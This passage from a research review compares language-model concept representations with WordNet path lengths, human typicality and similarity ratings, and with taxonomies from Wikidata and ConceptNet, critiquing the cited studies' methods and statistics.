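Typicality varies among members of one category. In 1976, Rosch and her colleagues described another pattern, across levels of the hierarchy. Someone who sees a picture of a golden delicious will usually call it an apple, not a golden delicious or a fruit. "Apple" is at the basic level, as are "hammer" and "chair".

Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020) summarise the experiments in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* People were faster to verify that an object was a chair than that it was furniture. When asked to list properties, they gave many more for "car" than for "vehicle", but only a few more for "sports car" than for "car", because most of what people know about sports cars applies to cars in general.

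In a tree where every link has the same length, these steps count equally, so link length doesn't distinguish the middle level from the levels above and below it. Depth doesn't identify the middle level either, because everyday names such as "dog" and "chair" are at different depths.

WordNet might still contain indirect signs of the basic level. Hollink and colleagues tested this on all 518 synsets under "hand tool", "edible fruit" and "musical instrument". Two of them labelled each synset as basic level or not, with a kappa of 0.73. The team then trained a classifier made of many decision trees on the 453 synsets where the two labels matched. Its nine features included a synset's depth, the length of its definition, the number of its hyponyms, the length of its shortest word and how common its words are in books.

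Depth was the most useful feature overall, ahead of word frequency. It ranked first for tools and fruit, and third for musical instruments. In tests within one domain, the classifier's median agreement with the labels (kappa) was 0.89 for fruit and 0.69 for music.

The classifier did much worse when the researchers trained it on two domains and tested it on the third. They then divided each structural feature, including depth, by its average in the domain.

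| New domain | Kappa with original features | Kappa after adjusting structural features |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Fruit | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Musical instruments | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The improvement fits the finding by Wang and Hirst and others that WordNet's levels are uneven, since depth was more useful when measured relative to its own domain. But the adjustment also changed the values for definition length and number of part–whole links, which differ a lot between the three domains, so depth may not account for all of the improvement.

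The labels also have a weakness because they are Hollink and colleagues' own judgments of which synsets are basic level, made without timing anyone or asking anyone to name a picture. One of them considered "berry" basic level, while the other chose "strawberry" and "blackberry". On the 65 synsets they disagreed about, a classifier trained on the rest did little better than chance. Some concepts may have no clear basic level, and for others it depends on the person. Experts can be as quick with specific names in their own field as with basic ones, so a single tree could not represent the preferred level of both a bird-watcher and a beginner.

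### Asking people for the hypernym

Cao, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition*, asked people to supply the links themselves by completing sentences such as "a dog is a kind of a ___". They recruited 48 people living in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or Canada through an online work platform. Four people answered each sentence with up to five single nouns.

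The study covered six relations (hypernym, hyponym, whole, part, antonym and synonym) with 40 sentence templates and 1,304 different target words. Hypernyms had seven templates, including "the word X has a more specific meaning than the word Y". The researchers used several wordings in case one suggested the wrong relation, and checked that the wordings produced similar answers.

They turned each answer into a triplet of the target word, the relation and the participant's word. They removed triplets whose answer was not a noun in WordNet and those whose two words have more than one relation in WordNet. They compared the remaining 28,494 triplets with a revised version of WordNet from the project behind Open English Wordnet.

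More than 60% of the triplets had none of the six kinds of direct link in WordNet. The match was especially poor for hypernyms, where fewer than 10% of the answers corresponded to a direct link. The table adds the indirect links, which the researchers reported separately. Its last two rows were calculated by subtraction.

| | Hypernym answers | Hyponym answers |
|---|---|---|
| Triplets | 11,739 | 5,721 |
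| Direct link in WordNet | 932 (8%) | 922 (16%) |
| Indirect link in the right direction | 1,895 (16%) | 1,331 (23%) |
| Direct link of another kind | 917 (8%) | 461 (8%) |
| None of these | 7,995 (68%) | 3,007 (53%) |

An answer with only an indirect link is still consistent with WordNet. For example, WordNet places cat under animal, though 7 links away. Counting indirect links raises the share of people's hypernyms that WordNet confirms from 8% to 24%. People named twice as many indirect hypernyms as direct ones, which matters more for probing because they often skip the levels that the target counts.

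That still leaves about two thirds of the hypernym answers. Some may point to real gaps in WordNet, such as the missing link from "rose" to "flower", which its editors added only in 2024. Others are probably loose associations, because people who may give up to five answers will sometimes run out of good ones. The table doesn't separate the two, since it appears to count each different answer once, however many people gave it. If it counted every response, four people answering all 10,979 sentences would have produced at least 43,916 answers, far more than the number of triplets. But Cao and colleagues found that missing links also predominated among answers that came up more than once, so one-off guesses can't be the whole explanation.

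Some answers given as hypernyms are hyponyms in WordNet. Of the hypernym answers that WordNet lists under a different relation, 43% are hyponyms when both words are abstract and 31% when both are physical, weighted by how common each answer was. Similarly, people in the HyperLex study sometimes struggled to say which word in a close pair was more general.

To find out whether people name close hypernyms more readily than distant ones, Cao and colleagues calculated an elicitation frequency for each answer:

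F(w, r, v) = f(w, r, v) / Σᵢ f(w, r, vᵢ)

Here f(w, r, v) is the number of times participants gave v in relation r to the target word w, and the sum covers all answers for the same word and relation. If "animal" made up 12 of 40 hypernym answers for "cat", its elicitation frequency would be 0.30.

Among the answers with a direct or indirect link, the Spearman correlation between this frequency and path length was −0.09 for hypernyms and −0.18 for hyponyms. People were very slightly less likely to name a distant word than a close one. The most popular answers were not more likely to have a direct link. As the researchers raised the minimum frequency, the share of hypernym answers with a direct link rose at first, then levelled off and finally dropped to zero. Only a few answers can remain at such high frequencies, so the drop may be based on a handful of words.

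Cao and colleagues conclude that path length does not indicate people's intuitions about hypernyms and hyponyms. The correlations don't fully support that conclusion. They cover only pairs that WordNet already connects upward or downward, which excludes most of the answers people gave. These pairs also span a narrow range of distances. About 87% of the linked hypernym answers and 94% of the linked hyponym answers are between one and four links from the target. Correlations tend to be low when one of the quantities barely varies.

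Pooling the answers to all the words could also hide a pattern, because the frequency of each answer to a word depends on how many rival answers that word has. In the invented example below, several popular answers that WordNet doesn't link to word A make up the other 55% of its answers.

| | Links to the answer | Elicitation frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Word A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Word B | 4, 5, 6 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 |

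Within each word, frequency falls with every extra link, so the correlation is −1, but across all six answers it is +0.54. Calculating the correlation for each target word and then averaging the results would avoid this reversal.

The participants also saw the target words without context. Cao and colleagues name this as a limitation, because they couldn't tell which sense a participant had in mind. Someone who thinks of "rock" as a material will give a different hypernym from someone who thinks of a boulder, and WordNet has both senses. The researchers looked for links between any senses of the target word and the participant's answer, which avoids rejecting a good answer but can match senses the participant didn't mean.

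Above all, how often people mention a word doesn't measure conceptual distance. Cao and colleagues suggest that participants may prefer basic-level words because they come to mind easily. Someone could name "dog" first when given "poodle" and still order "poodle", "dog" and "animal" exactly as WordNet does. The study does show that the nearest hypernym in WordNet is often not the one people think of. To learn how far apart people consider two concepts, researchers have to ask them to compare the two directly.

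### Similar or merely related?

Of people's judgments, similarity ratings follow WordNet's path lengths most closely, provided that people don't confuse similarity with relatedness. Resnik gave the example that cars seem more closely related to gasoline than to bicycles but are more similar to bicycles. Budanitsky and Hirst, in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness* (2006), treat similarity as a special case of relatedness. Two things can also be related because one is part of the other, they are opposites, or they occur together, like penguins and Antarctica.

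Is-a links capture only similarity in kind. A short path connects "car" and "bicycle" because both are vehicles, while "car" and "gasoline" share only a much more general category. A mismatch between path length and people's ratings of relatedness is not a fault in path length, because the is-a hierarchy wasn't designed to capture relatedness.

The oldest similarity data come from Rubenstein and Goodenough, who in 1965 had 51 people rate 65 noun pairs from 0 to 4 for similarity of meaning. In 1991, Miller and Charles had 38 people rate 30 of these pairs again. Budanitsky and Hirst compared both sets of ratings with five WordNet measures. Leacock and Chodorow's measure, which ranks noun pairs exactly as path length does, correlated at 0.84 with the ratings of the 65 pairs and 0.82 with those of the 30. The other four measures had correlations between 0.74 and 0.85, and none of the differences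 between them was statistically significant.

These figures are high. When Resnik repeated Miller and Charles's experiment with ten people, their individual ratings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original mean ratings. But the task is easy because Miller and Charles chose ten pairs each from the high, middle and low parts of the scale, ranging from synonyms such as "midday" and "noon" to unrelated words such as "noon" and "string". Yang and Yin ran a similar test on 666 noun pairs from SimLex-999, and the correlation for path length was only 0.58.

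People rated "furnace" and "stove" 3.11 out of 4 for similarity and "bird" and "woodland" 1.24, but both pairs were 7 links apart in the version of WordNet that Budanitsky and Hirst used. Birds and woodlands are related, which may have raised their rating a little, but a furnace and a stove are obviously similar, and their path length doesn't reflect that.

SimLex-999, whose ratings also run from 0 to 10, makes it possible to compare how similarity and is-a ratings change with distance. The figures below, both sets from Vulić and colleagues, are average ratings for pairs in which one word is a hypernym of the other.

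| Links between the words | "Is X a type of Y?" (HyperLex nouns) | "How similar are X and Y?" (SimLex-999) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.99 | 6.62 |
| 2 | 8.31 | 6.19 |
| 3 | 8.39 | 5.70 |

Similarity ratings fall with every extra link, as path length predicts, while agreement with the is-a sentence rises slightly. The two datasets contain different words, so the choice of words may explain part of the contrast. Still, it makes sense that a cat is clearly an animal but not especially similar to "an animal" in general. "Mouse" and "rat" show the opposite pattern, since people rated them 7.78 for similarity but gave 2.22 when asked whether a mouse is a type of rat.

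Relatedness was measured separately in the free-association experiment behind HyperLex, which used about 5,000 prompt words and produced more than 72,000 pairs. The share of people who gave a particular answer measures how strongly the two words are associated. WordSim-353, a set of 353 rated pairs, separates relatedness from similarity less clearly because its raters judged similar pairs and merely related ones on the same scale. Later researchers selected 203 of its pairs as a test of similarity. Using the full set to judge path length would penalise path length for cases such as "software" and "computer", which Wang and Hirst had already found.

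Even with good similarity ratings, word senses remain a problem. Budanitsky and Hirst point out that people rate words, while WordNet's distances are between senses. Researchers could put each word in a sentence that makes the intended sense clear, but the sentence might also change how similar the two things seem. Without context, people tend to choose senses that make the two words fit together, which would at least match the usual practice of using the distance between the words' closest synsets.

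## Do language models follow human typicality and relatedness better than WordNet?

A language model could organise concepts much as people do and still score poorly against WordNet's path lengths, because people's judgments often differ from those path lengths. Researchers can check this by comparing models directly with human judgments. So far, models have matched human ratings of similarity well but ratings of typicality (how good an example of its category an item is) rather poorly, though the typicality scores depend a lot on how researchers measured them.

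### Typicality ratings from the 1970s

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with three classic sets of typicality ratings, which they digitised. Two sets are Rosch's, from 1973 (48 items in 8 categories) and 1975 (552 items in 10 categories). The third is from a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (449 items in 18 categories). According to these ratings, an orange is a typical fruit and a squash is not, and a dress is more typical clothing than a Band-Aid.

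The researchers first tested whether models group the items as people do. They used k-means to sort each model's vectors into as many clusters as there are human categories. K-means assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest centroid (the average of the cluster's vectors), recalculates the centroids and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The researchers measured agreement with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

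The average AMI was about 0.45 for static vectors (the fixed vectors a model stores for each token) and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60 with 340 million parameters, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The 0.45 average is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which lists static scores separately for each set of ratings, none above 0.29.

For typicality, Shani and colleagues used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

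cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If a model shares the human typicality gradient, "robin" should have a higher cosine similarity to "bird" than "penguin" does. The main text describes comparing each item with the category's name, as here, but the appendix captions describe comparing it with the cluster's centroid. The two methods can give different results, since a general word like "bird" appears in many sentences where "robin" would be odd. In the captions, higher ratings also mean less typical items, so the researchers presumably reversed the ratings before counting positive correlations as agreement.

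The table gives Spearman correlations between typicality ratings and cosines for a selection of the static vectors.

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| T5 large | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
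| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The 1973 column is the least reliable because it covers only 48 items, so BERT's 0.38 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Word2Vec, which dates from 2013, scores best on the two larger sets. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scored almost zero, which fits poorly with the researchers' suggestion that models trained to represent words do better than models trained to predict the next one.

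Most typicality correlations were even weaker at the layer where a model's clusters best matched human categories. BERT's correlation with the 1975 ratings was 0.15 at that layer, down from 0.28, and Llama 3's was 0.02, down from 0.16.

### Do models compress typicality away?

Shani and colleagues explain the weak scores by compression. In their view, models pack concepts into tight groups and lose the differences between members, while people keep those differences at some cost in efficiency. They measure the balance with

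L = I(X; C) + β · D

I(X; C) = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

Here n is the number of items, n_c is the number in cluster c, and the sum covers all clusters. I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. With eight items, it is 0 bits for a single cluster, 1 bit for two clusters of four, and 3 bits if every item has its own cluster. D, the distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centroid of its cluster, which is zero when every item has its own cluster. A low L means few, compact clusters, and β sets the weight given to compactness.

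With β set to 1, the models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models are more efficient than people by this measure.

The method almost guarantees this result, because k-means searches for the grouping with the smallest distortion in the model's own vector space. Almost any other grouping into the same number of clusters will have a larger D, whether it comes from people, WordNet or another source. The other term, I(X; C), also puts the human categories at a disadvantage. For a given number of clusters, it is highest when the clusters are the same size, and the 1975 ratings average 55 items per category. If the ten categories are about equal in size, I(X; C) is close to its maximum of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, but only because of how many items Rosch chose to include in each.

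L also depends on the length of a model's vectors. Doubling every vector would quadruple D without changing how any two concepts compare.

Even if L measures compression, the explanation fits the rest of the data badly. BERT, the CLIP text encoders, Word2Vec and GloVe achieved the lowest distortion for a given number of bits, so they should have lost the most typicality, but they have the highest typicality correlations in the study.

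### Kinds of dog and kinds of glass

The 1970s ratings mostly concern broad categories such as "bird" and "furniture". Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, studied narrower ones, such as "dog", "glass" and "fir". They gave 365 native Italian speakers lists of 15 or 16 everyday concepts and asked them to name as many types of each as they could. The study covered 187 concepts and produced 24,659 answers. The researchers kept the 1,696 types that at least a tenth of participants had named.

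They ranked the types of each concept by availability, a score that rises when more people name a type and when they name it earlier. For "dog", the top five were labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. People usually find typical members easier to produce, so availability is related to typicality, though not identical to it.

Eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, two of them also trained on images, then did the same task. They often invented types. Depending on the model, only 53% to 82% of answers appeared in a large collection of Italian web text, and the rest included a "red California fir" that doesn't exist. The model closest to people, Mistral's NeMo, shared only 24% of its five most available types with theirs. For "dog", though, three of its top five were also in the human list.

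The models might encode which type is typical even if they don't produce it first, so Pedrotti and colleagues also used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. They compared two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one with the most available type and one with the least. For "glass", the two types were a glass tumbler and a shot glass. A model scored a point if the sentence with the more available type had the lower perplexity, so random guessing would score about 50%.

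| Model | Up to 5 types | 6 to 10 types | More than 10 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| NeMo 12B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Idefics2 8B (text and images) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA 7B (text and images) | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
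| Average | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

In categories with more than ten types, the average is no better than guessing. Pedrotti and colleagues suggest that one type dominates when people can think of only a few, while the types in larger categories are more evenly matched. At least a tenth of the participants named each of the 31 types of "dog", so even the last breed on the list was fairly familiar.

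A second breakdown supports this explanation. Average accuracy was 0.47 when the two types differed by less than 0.2 in availability, and 0.61 when they differed by more than 0.4. Each group contains only 55 to 75 pairs, so each model's accuracy has a margin of error of 11 to 13 percentage points. The general trend is more reliable than the differences between models.

Perplexity is also an imperfect test because it is computed over the whole sentence, including the name of the type. A sentence about chihuahuas may have high perplexity because "chihuahua" is a rare word, regardless of what the model has learned about dogs.

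The models had more trouble with concepts higher in the hierarchy. Given up to ten types, they picked the right everyday concept out of 187 in 84% to 98% of cases, but the right broad category out of only 12 in 38% to 64%. The names may have helped with the everyday concepts. For example, the Italian for "Christmas tree", *abete di Natale*, contains the word for "fir". Models also did nearly perfectly on animals and vehicles but poorly on hobbies and stationery. Pedrotti and colleagues suspect that facts like "a lion is a mammal" appear in texts more often than facts like "dominoes is a game".

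### Similarity and relatedness

Models have done much better on similarity. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained a vector for each concept from a description, which avoids ambiguous words. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 a series of descriptions paired with the words they describe, then a description on its own, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the vector from the second-to-last layer when the model was about to produce "moon". After 24 example pairs, the model named 89% of everyday objects correctly.

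On SimLex-999, similarities between these vectors correlated with people's ratings at 0.78. The correlation was 0.46 for fastText's fixed vectors and 0.51 for DeConf, which combines Word2Vec vectors with information from WordNet.

Xu and colleagues also used judgments about THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. People had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers predicted each choice by finding the two objects with the most similar model vectors and taking the third. These predictions were right 52.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and about 67.7% for the best possible prediction, given that people disagree with one another. The model's vectors therefore covered 56% of the distance between guessing and the best possible accuracy, compared with 48% for DeConf and 30% for fastText. Most of the model's errors came from choices based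 on colour or texture, which people could see in the pictures.

Xu and colleagues assigned each of 962 objects to one of 23 broad categories by finding the nearest category centroid, calculated without the object being tested. They got 91% of the objects right. This supports the finding by Shani and colleagues that models recover human categories, and it doesn't depend on that paper's disputed figure for static vectors.

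Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, found that the input vectors of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model match human ratings of similarity better than ratings of relatedness. On WordSim-353, the correlation was 0.56 for pairs chosen to test similarity, such as "car" and "truck", but only 0.21 for pairs chosen to test relatedness, such as "car" and "road". The gap was much smaller for the older GloVe vectors, which scored 0.59 and 0.50.

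Pythia's input vectors therefore reflect similarity of kind more than association, as do WordNet's is-a links. A language model still has to learn that cars go with roads to predict text about driving. It may store such associations in later layers, which this study did not test.

### Why are the typicality scores so low?

Earlier results differed on how closely language models match human typicality ratings. According to Pedrotti and colleagues, Kanishka Misra, Allyson Ettinger and Julia Rayz (2021) tested language models on sentences such as "football is a sport" and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with human ratings. The models distinguished typical from atypical category members less sharply than people do. Heyman and Heyman (2024), by contrast, obtained typicality ratings from ChatGPT and reported correlations of 0.60 to 0.64, comparable to those of human participants.

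One possible explanation is that the models lack the typicality gradient. The scores for Llama and Qwen fit this, as do the chance-level results on large Italian categories. Text does contain the information, since Word2Vec learns some of it from text alone. But a static vector in a large model is only the input to dozens of layers, so its weak score is little evidence of what the whole model has learned. The ChatGPT result also counts against a general lack of typicality, unless the published ratings were in its training data. Pedrotti and colleagues ruled out that problem in their own study by using unreleased answers collected in 2023.

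Cosine similarity may also miss an existing typicality gradient. It combines all the dimensions of a vector, and Papadimitriou and Prince point to earlier work showing that a few oversized dimensions can distort it while hardly affecting what the model does. Typicality could depend on a few other dimensions, whose contribution the oversized ones could hide.

Xu and colleagues found graded knowledge of this kind by choosing a direction in advance. To rank animals by size, they subtracted the vector for a very small animal from the vector for a very large one:

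size = v(whale) − v(ant)

They then measured where the other animals fell along this line. Across 52 category-property pairs, the median correlation between these positions and people's ratings was 0.82. The vectors came from the same Llama 3 model whose cosine similarities barely tracked typicality in the study by Shani and colleagues. Size and speed are different from typicality, and the prompt included examples of both extremes, but the model clearly represents fine differences between members of a category.

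The prompt matters as well. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) presented about 1,000 words to language models in a neutral sentence and in sentences that drew attention to a word's category, sensory properties, typical situation, emotional associations or general knowledge. Each word's vector moved in its own direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. If a new prompt moves "robin" and "penguin" differently, it can change which of them is closer to "bird". Shani and colleagues tried eight prompts on eight models, but they seem to have judged the prompts by AMI, which doesn't show that the typicality scores are stable across prompts.

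Problems with the ratings are the weakest explanation of the low scores. Rosch's participants made their judgments half a century ago, and people elsewhere may have other ideas of a typical vegetable or vehicle. But noisy ratings would lower every model's score, and Word2Vec reached 0.44 on the same items where Llama 3 reached 0.16, so the ratings can be predicted from text at least that well. The Italian data are recent and still gave modest results, although models trained largely on English may not share Italian speakers' habits. Shani and colleagues also found weak typicality scores in four other languages, but they machine-translated the American items instead of collecting new ratings, so this doesn't test for cultural differences.

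On this evidence, I would put most weight on the measure, at least for the large models.

None of these studies trained a probe on the typicality ratings of some categories and scored it on the ratings of others, which would be a direct test.

### Scoring models against WordNet and people on the same words

Rosch's 1973 items include "bat" as a very atypical bird. In WordNet 3.0, "bat" and "robin" are both 4 links from "bird", though the path from "bat" goes up to "vertebrate" and down again. A model would do better than this if it placed "robin" even slightly closer than "bat" to "bird". WordNet does correctly leave "bat" out of the hyponyms of "bird".

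WordNet may still contain information that a model's vectors lack. Pedrotti and colleagues report that Renner and colleagues (2023) predicted typicality best by combining BERT with measures from WordNet.

On SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, Xu and colleagues got 0.78 from Llama 3, while Yang and Yin got 0.58 from WordNet path length. The model is probably the better predictor, but the gap of 0.20 is not a fair measure of its lead. Yang and Yin used only the 666 noun pairs, while Xu and colleagues also included verbs and adjectives. The model's example descriptions for this test also came from WordNet. If the descriptions of the test words did too, they often named a word's hypernym, so part of the model's score may come from WordNet itself.

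Neither result shows whether the model's vectors are closer to people's judgments or to WordNet's distances. To find out, researchers would have to score the same vectors against both targets on the same words, and none of the five studies in this section does that. Comparing scores from separate studies does not replace this test.

Orhan and colleagues' 0.42 for path length in Llama 2 came from a trained distance probe, which adjusts the model's space to fit its target. The 0.16 for typicality in Llama 3 came from cosines computed in the unadjusted space. Training alone might account for the difference.

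The range of the words matters too. Typicality ratings compare members of one category, which are all fairly alike, whereas path lengths in a probing study run from close siblings to pairs with nothing in common. Narrowing the range lowers a correlation r to

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the narrower standard deviation divided by the wider one. A correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.35 if the standard deviation halves, even though the model is exactly the same.

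The studies also use different correlation coefficients. Papadimitriou and Prince describe using Kendall's, which usually gives lower values than Spearman's for the same data. If the data are roughly normally distributed, Pythia's 0.56 for similarity corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.76. Pythia's score is therefore either just below the 0.58 for path length or far above it, depending on the coefficient. The two scores also come from different word pairs, so they wouldn't be directly comparable even with the same coefficient.

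Results over the course of training are also hard to compare. In Pythia's input vectors, agreement with SimLex-999 came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Orhan and colleagues found that WordNet distances became recoverable only gradually in a Pythia model. The two studies used different layers, words and methods, so their results don't establish that models learn human similarity before WordNet's hierarchy.

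Yang and Yin come closest to a direct comparison, because their 666 noun pairs have human ratings, WordNet scores and similarities from BERT's vectors. But those vectors came from WordNet's definitions, and Yang and Yin did not train a probe.

THINGS would suit a test of newer models, since it already includes both human judgments and a WordNet synset for each object. Path length can also be used for the odd-one-out task. It gives the correct answer, "chair", for "dog", "cat" and "chair". It gives no answer for "robin", "penguin" and "ostrich", because "ostrich" is 6 links from each of the other two and they are 8 links from each other. Many people would probably group the two flightless birds, and researchers could check whether a model's vectors do the same.

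## Do the results hold with hierarchies from Wikidata or ConceptNet?

The probes that predict path length have all used WordNet, so a low correlation could come from the model or from the choices of WordNet's editors. A second hierarchy, built by different people using a different method, would help separate the two. Wikidata and ConceptNet are the obvious candidates because both are large and free and have many is-a links. But both have faults, and ConceptNet copies some of its links from WordNet.

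### How Wikidata's volunteers build a taxonomy

Wikidata is a free database of facts that volunteers edit. Like WordNet since version 2.1, it distinguishes individuals from classes, using one property for "instance of" (Paris is an instance of "city") and another for "subclass of". In principle, the "subclass of" statements form a taxonomy with "entity" at the root, as in WordNet.

Peng, Bonald and Alam (2024) point out in *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* that contributors often confuse "instance of" and "subclass of". "Scientist" is a subclass of "person" but also an instance of "profession", and "hydrogen" is both an instance of "chemical element" and a subclass of "energetic material". Such pairs of statements aren't necessarily wrong, but measuring distances requires deciding whether hydrogen counts as a class. WordNet's editors settled similar questions by reading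 some 24,000 synsets, which is hardly possible with Wikidata's four million classes.

A chain of subclass links can also imply an absurd classification. In Wikidata, "city" was a subclass of "spatial entity", which was a subclass of "geometric object", which was a subclass of "mathematical object". This put "city" 3 links from "mathematical object", closer than "dog" is to "cat" in WordNet.

Some chains run in a circle, for example from "axiom" to "first principle" to "principle" and back to "axiom". Others have shortcuts, such as a link that joined "airport" directly to "station". "Airport" was already a subclass of "aerodrome", and "aerodrome" of "station", so the direct link was redundant, but it cut the distance between "airport" and "station" from 2 to 1.

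*WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) gives newer counts. The two papers extracted the taxonomy somewhat differently, which may account for some of the changes between the columns.

| | March 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 4.1 million | 4.2 million |
| Depth of the taxonomy | 20 | 22 |
| Cycles | 35 | 36 |
| Redundant links | about 500,000 | 511,000 |
| Average number of paths to the root | 37 | 75 |

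In 2024, about one link in ten was redundant. The number of paths is a bigger problem for a distance probe, because a second parent was enough to distort the distances of "dog" in WordNet.

### Cleaning Wikidata with language models

In 2024 Peng and colleagues produced WiKC, a cleaned version of Wikidata's class hierarchy. They dropped classes without instances, classes without English names and the controversial class of scholarly articles, which left about 40,000 classes and 53,000 links. For each link, they then gave the language model Mixtral the names and descriptions of the two classes and asked it to label their relation as "subclass of", "superclass of", "equivalent", "irrelevant" or "none".

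WiKC omits most links that the model classified as irrelevant, including the one that had placed cities under mathematical objects. It also merges equivalent classes and leaves out redundant links and classes that seemed rare or uninformative. It has about 17,000 classes and 20,000 links, a depth of 13 and an average of 2.9 paths to the root.

To check the result, the team used Mixtral again, asking it whether statements such as "Paris is a city or town" were true, using ancestors from both taxonomies. WiKC did better at every depth. But because the check relied on the same model, it would have missed any mistake Mixtral made consistently. Mixtral also sometimes contradicted itself. In one case it correctly explained that an input device is a kind of physical interface, then gave the opposite answer.

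The 2026 version, WiCleanData, relies on a majority vote of three models from different companies. For each link from A to B, a model answers two questions: is A a subclass of B, and is B a subclass of A? A yes followed by a no confirms the link, and two yeses mean that the classes are equivalent. The resulting hierarchy has 35,000 classes and an average of five paths to the root. The models still judge each link separately, so "book" is correctly a kind of communications medium but also, several links higher, a kind of state.

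These clean-ups make Wikidata easier to use but less suitable as an independent target for a probe. One of the three voters was Qwen3-32B, so probing a smaller Qwen3 model against WiCleanData would partly test whether two related models agree. The pruning rules also change the distances between classes. WiKC deletes any class with one parent, one child and no instances of its own, such as "spacetime region", which shortens each path through that class by one link.

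### ConceptNet's links between words

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday facts from volunteers. It joins words and phrases with labelled links such as "used for", "part of" and "is a". *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with more than 21 million links in many languages, of which 18.1 million come from Wiktionary. Other sources include online games designed to collect common knowledge, the OpenCyc hierarchy, and Open Multilingual WordNet, which contains Princeton WordNet.

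A node in ConceptNet usually represents a word with all its meanings. "Lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share a node, although some sources also supply a separate node for the noun. Speer and colleagues chose this design because text is ambiguous in the same way. But it's a serious drawback for measuring distance, because a path can enter a word through one meaning and leave through another.

ConceptNet doesn't try to separate classes from individuals either. Its documentation says the "is a" link covers both subtypes and specific instances, because ordinary language often blurs the two.

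The volunteers' contributions vary a great deal. ConceptNet's *Edge list* includes the sensible "leather is a material", which seven people supported, alongside "Hongkong is a in china" and "repetition is a a way of". ConceptNet's *dolphins* page, a separate node from the singular, lists "mammals", "bigger than most fish" and "smaller than whales" as parents. All three are true of dolphins, but "bigger than most fish" is not really a hypernym. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024), which used ConceptNet to find concepts for explaining models, removed duplicates, leading articles and any phrase of more than three words.

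ConceptNet imports some of its links from WordNet. For example, its *river dolphin* page lists "dolphin" as the only parent, with Open Multilingual WordNet as the only source. Counting a model's success on this link in both resources would count the same result twice. A comparison therefore has to remove the links that ConceptNet gets only from WordNet.

At first sight the overlap looks too small to matter. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) put it at 2.60% of links, with is-a links the most widely shared. Such percentages can mislead when one collection is much larger than the other. The paper uses the Jaccard score,

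J = (links in both) / (links in either)

and if 100,000 links from one resource were all contained in another with 3 million, J would be only 3.3%. A low score is compatible with ConceptNet having copied nearly everything.

Wikidata looks more independent of WordNet. *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (2020) extracted Wikidata's everyday knowledge, which shared 1,613 links with WordNet and 2,386 with ConceptNet. The paper matched links by their wording, so it probably missed some that use different names for the same thing. Even so, most of the links a probe would have to predict would be new.

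### From "dolphin" to "mammal"

The word "dolphin" shows how much the target depends on the resource. WordNet 3.0 lists two senses for it, which onlineordbog.dk's *English dictionary* reproduces. The first is a food fish also known as mahimahi, with the hypernym "percoid fish", and the second is the small whale, with the hypernym "toothed whale". Researchers who always take the first synset would therefore get the fish, which is 14 links from the animal most readers have in mind.

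ConceptNet's *dolphin* page combines all senses of the word and lists nine parents, including "toothed whale", "fish", "edible fish", "a marine mammal" and "software" (a file manager is also called Dolphin). "Mammal" isn't on the list, but the *bottlenose dolphin* page has both "dolphin" and "mammal" as direct parents, so two links connect "dolphin" to "mammal" through "bottlenose dolphin".

The table also includes the small tree of organisms that Sakata and colleagues used in the probing study below.

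| Hierarchy | Direct parent of "dolphin" | Links to "mammal" | Links to "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet 3.0, whale sense | toothed whale | 6 | 9 |
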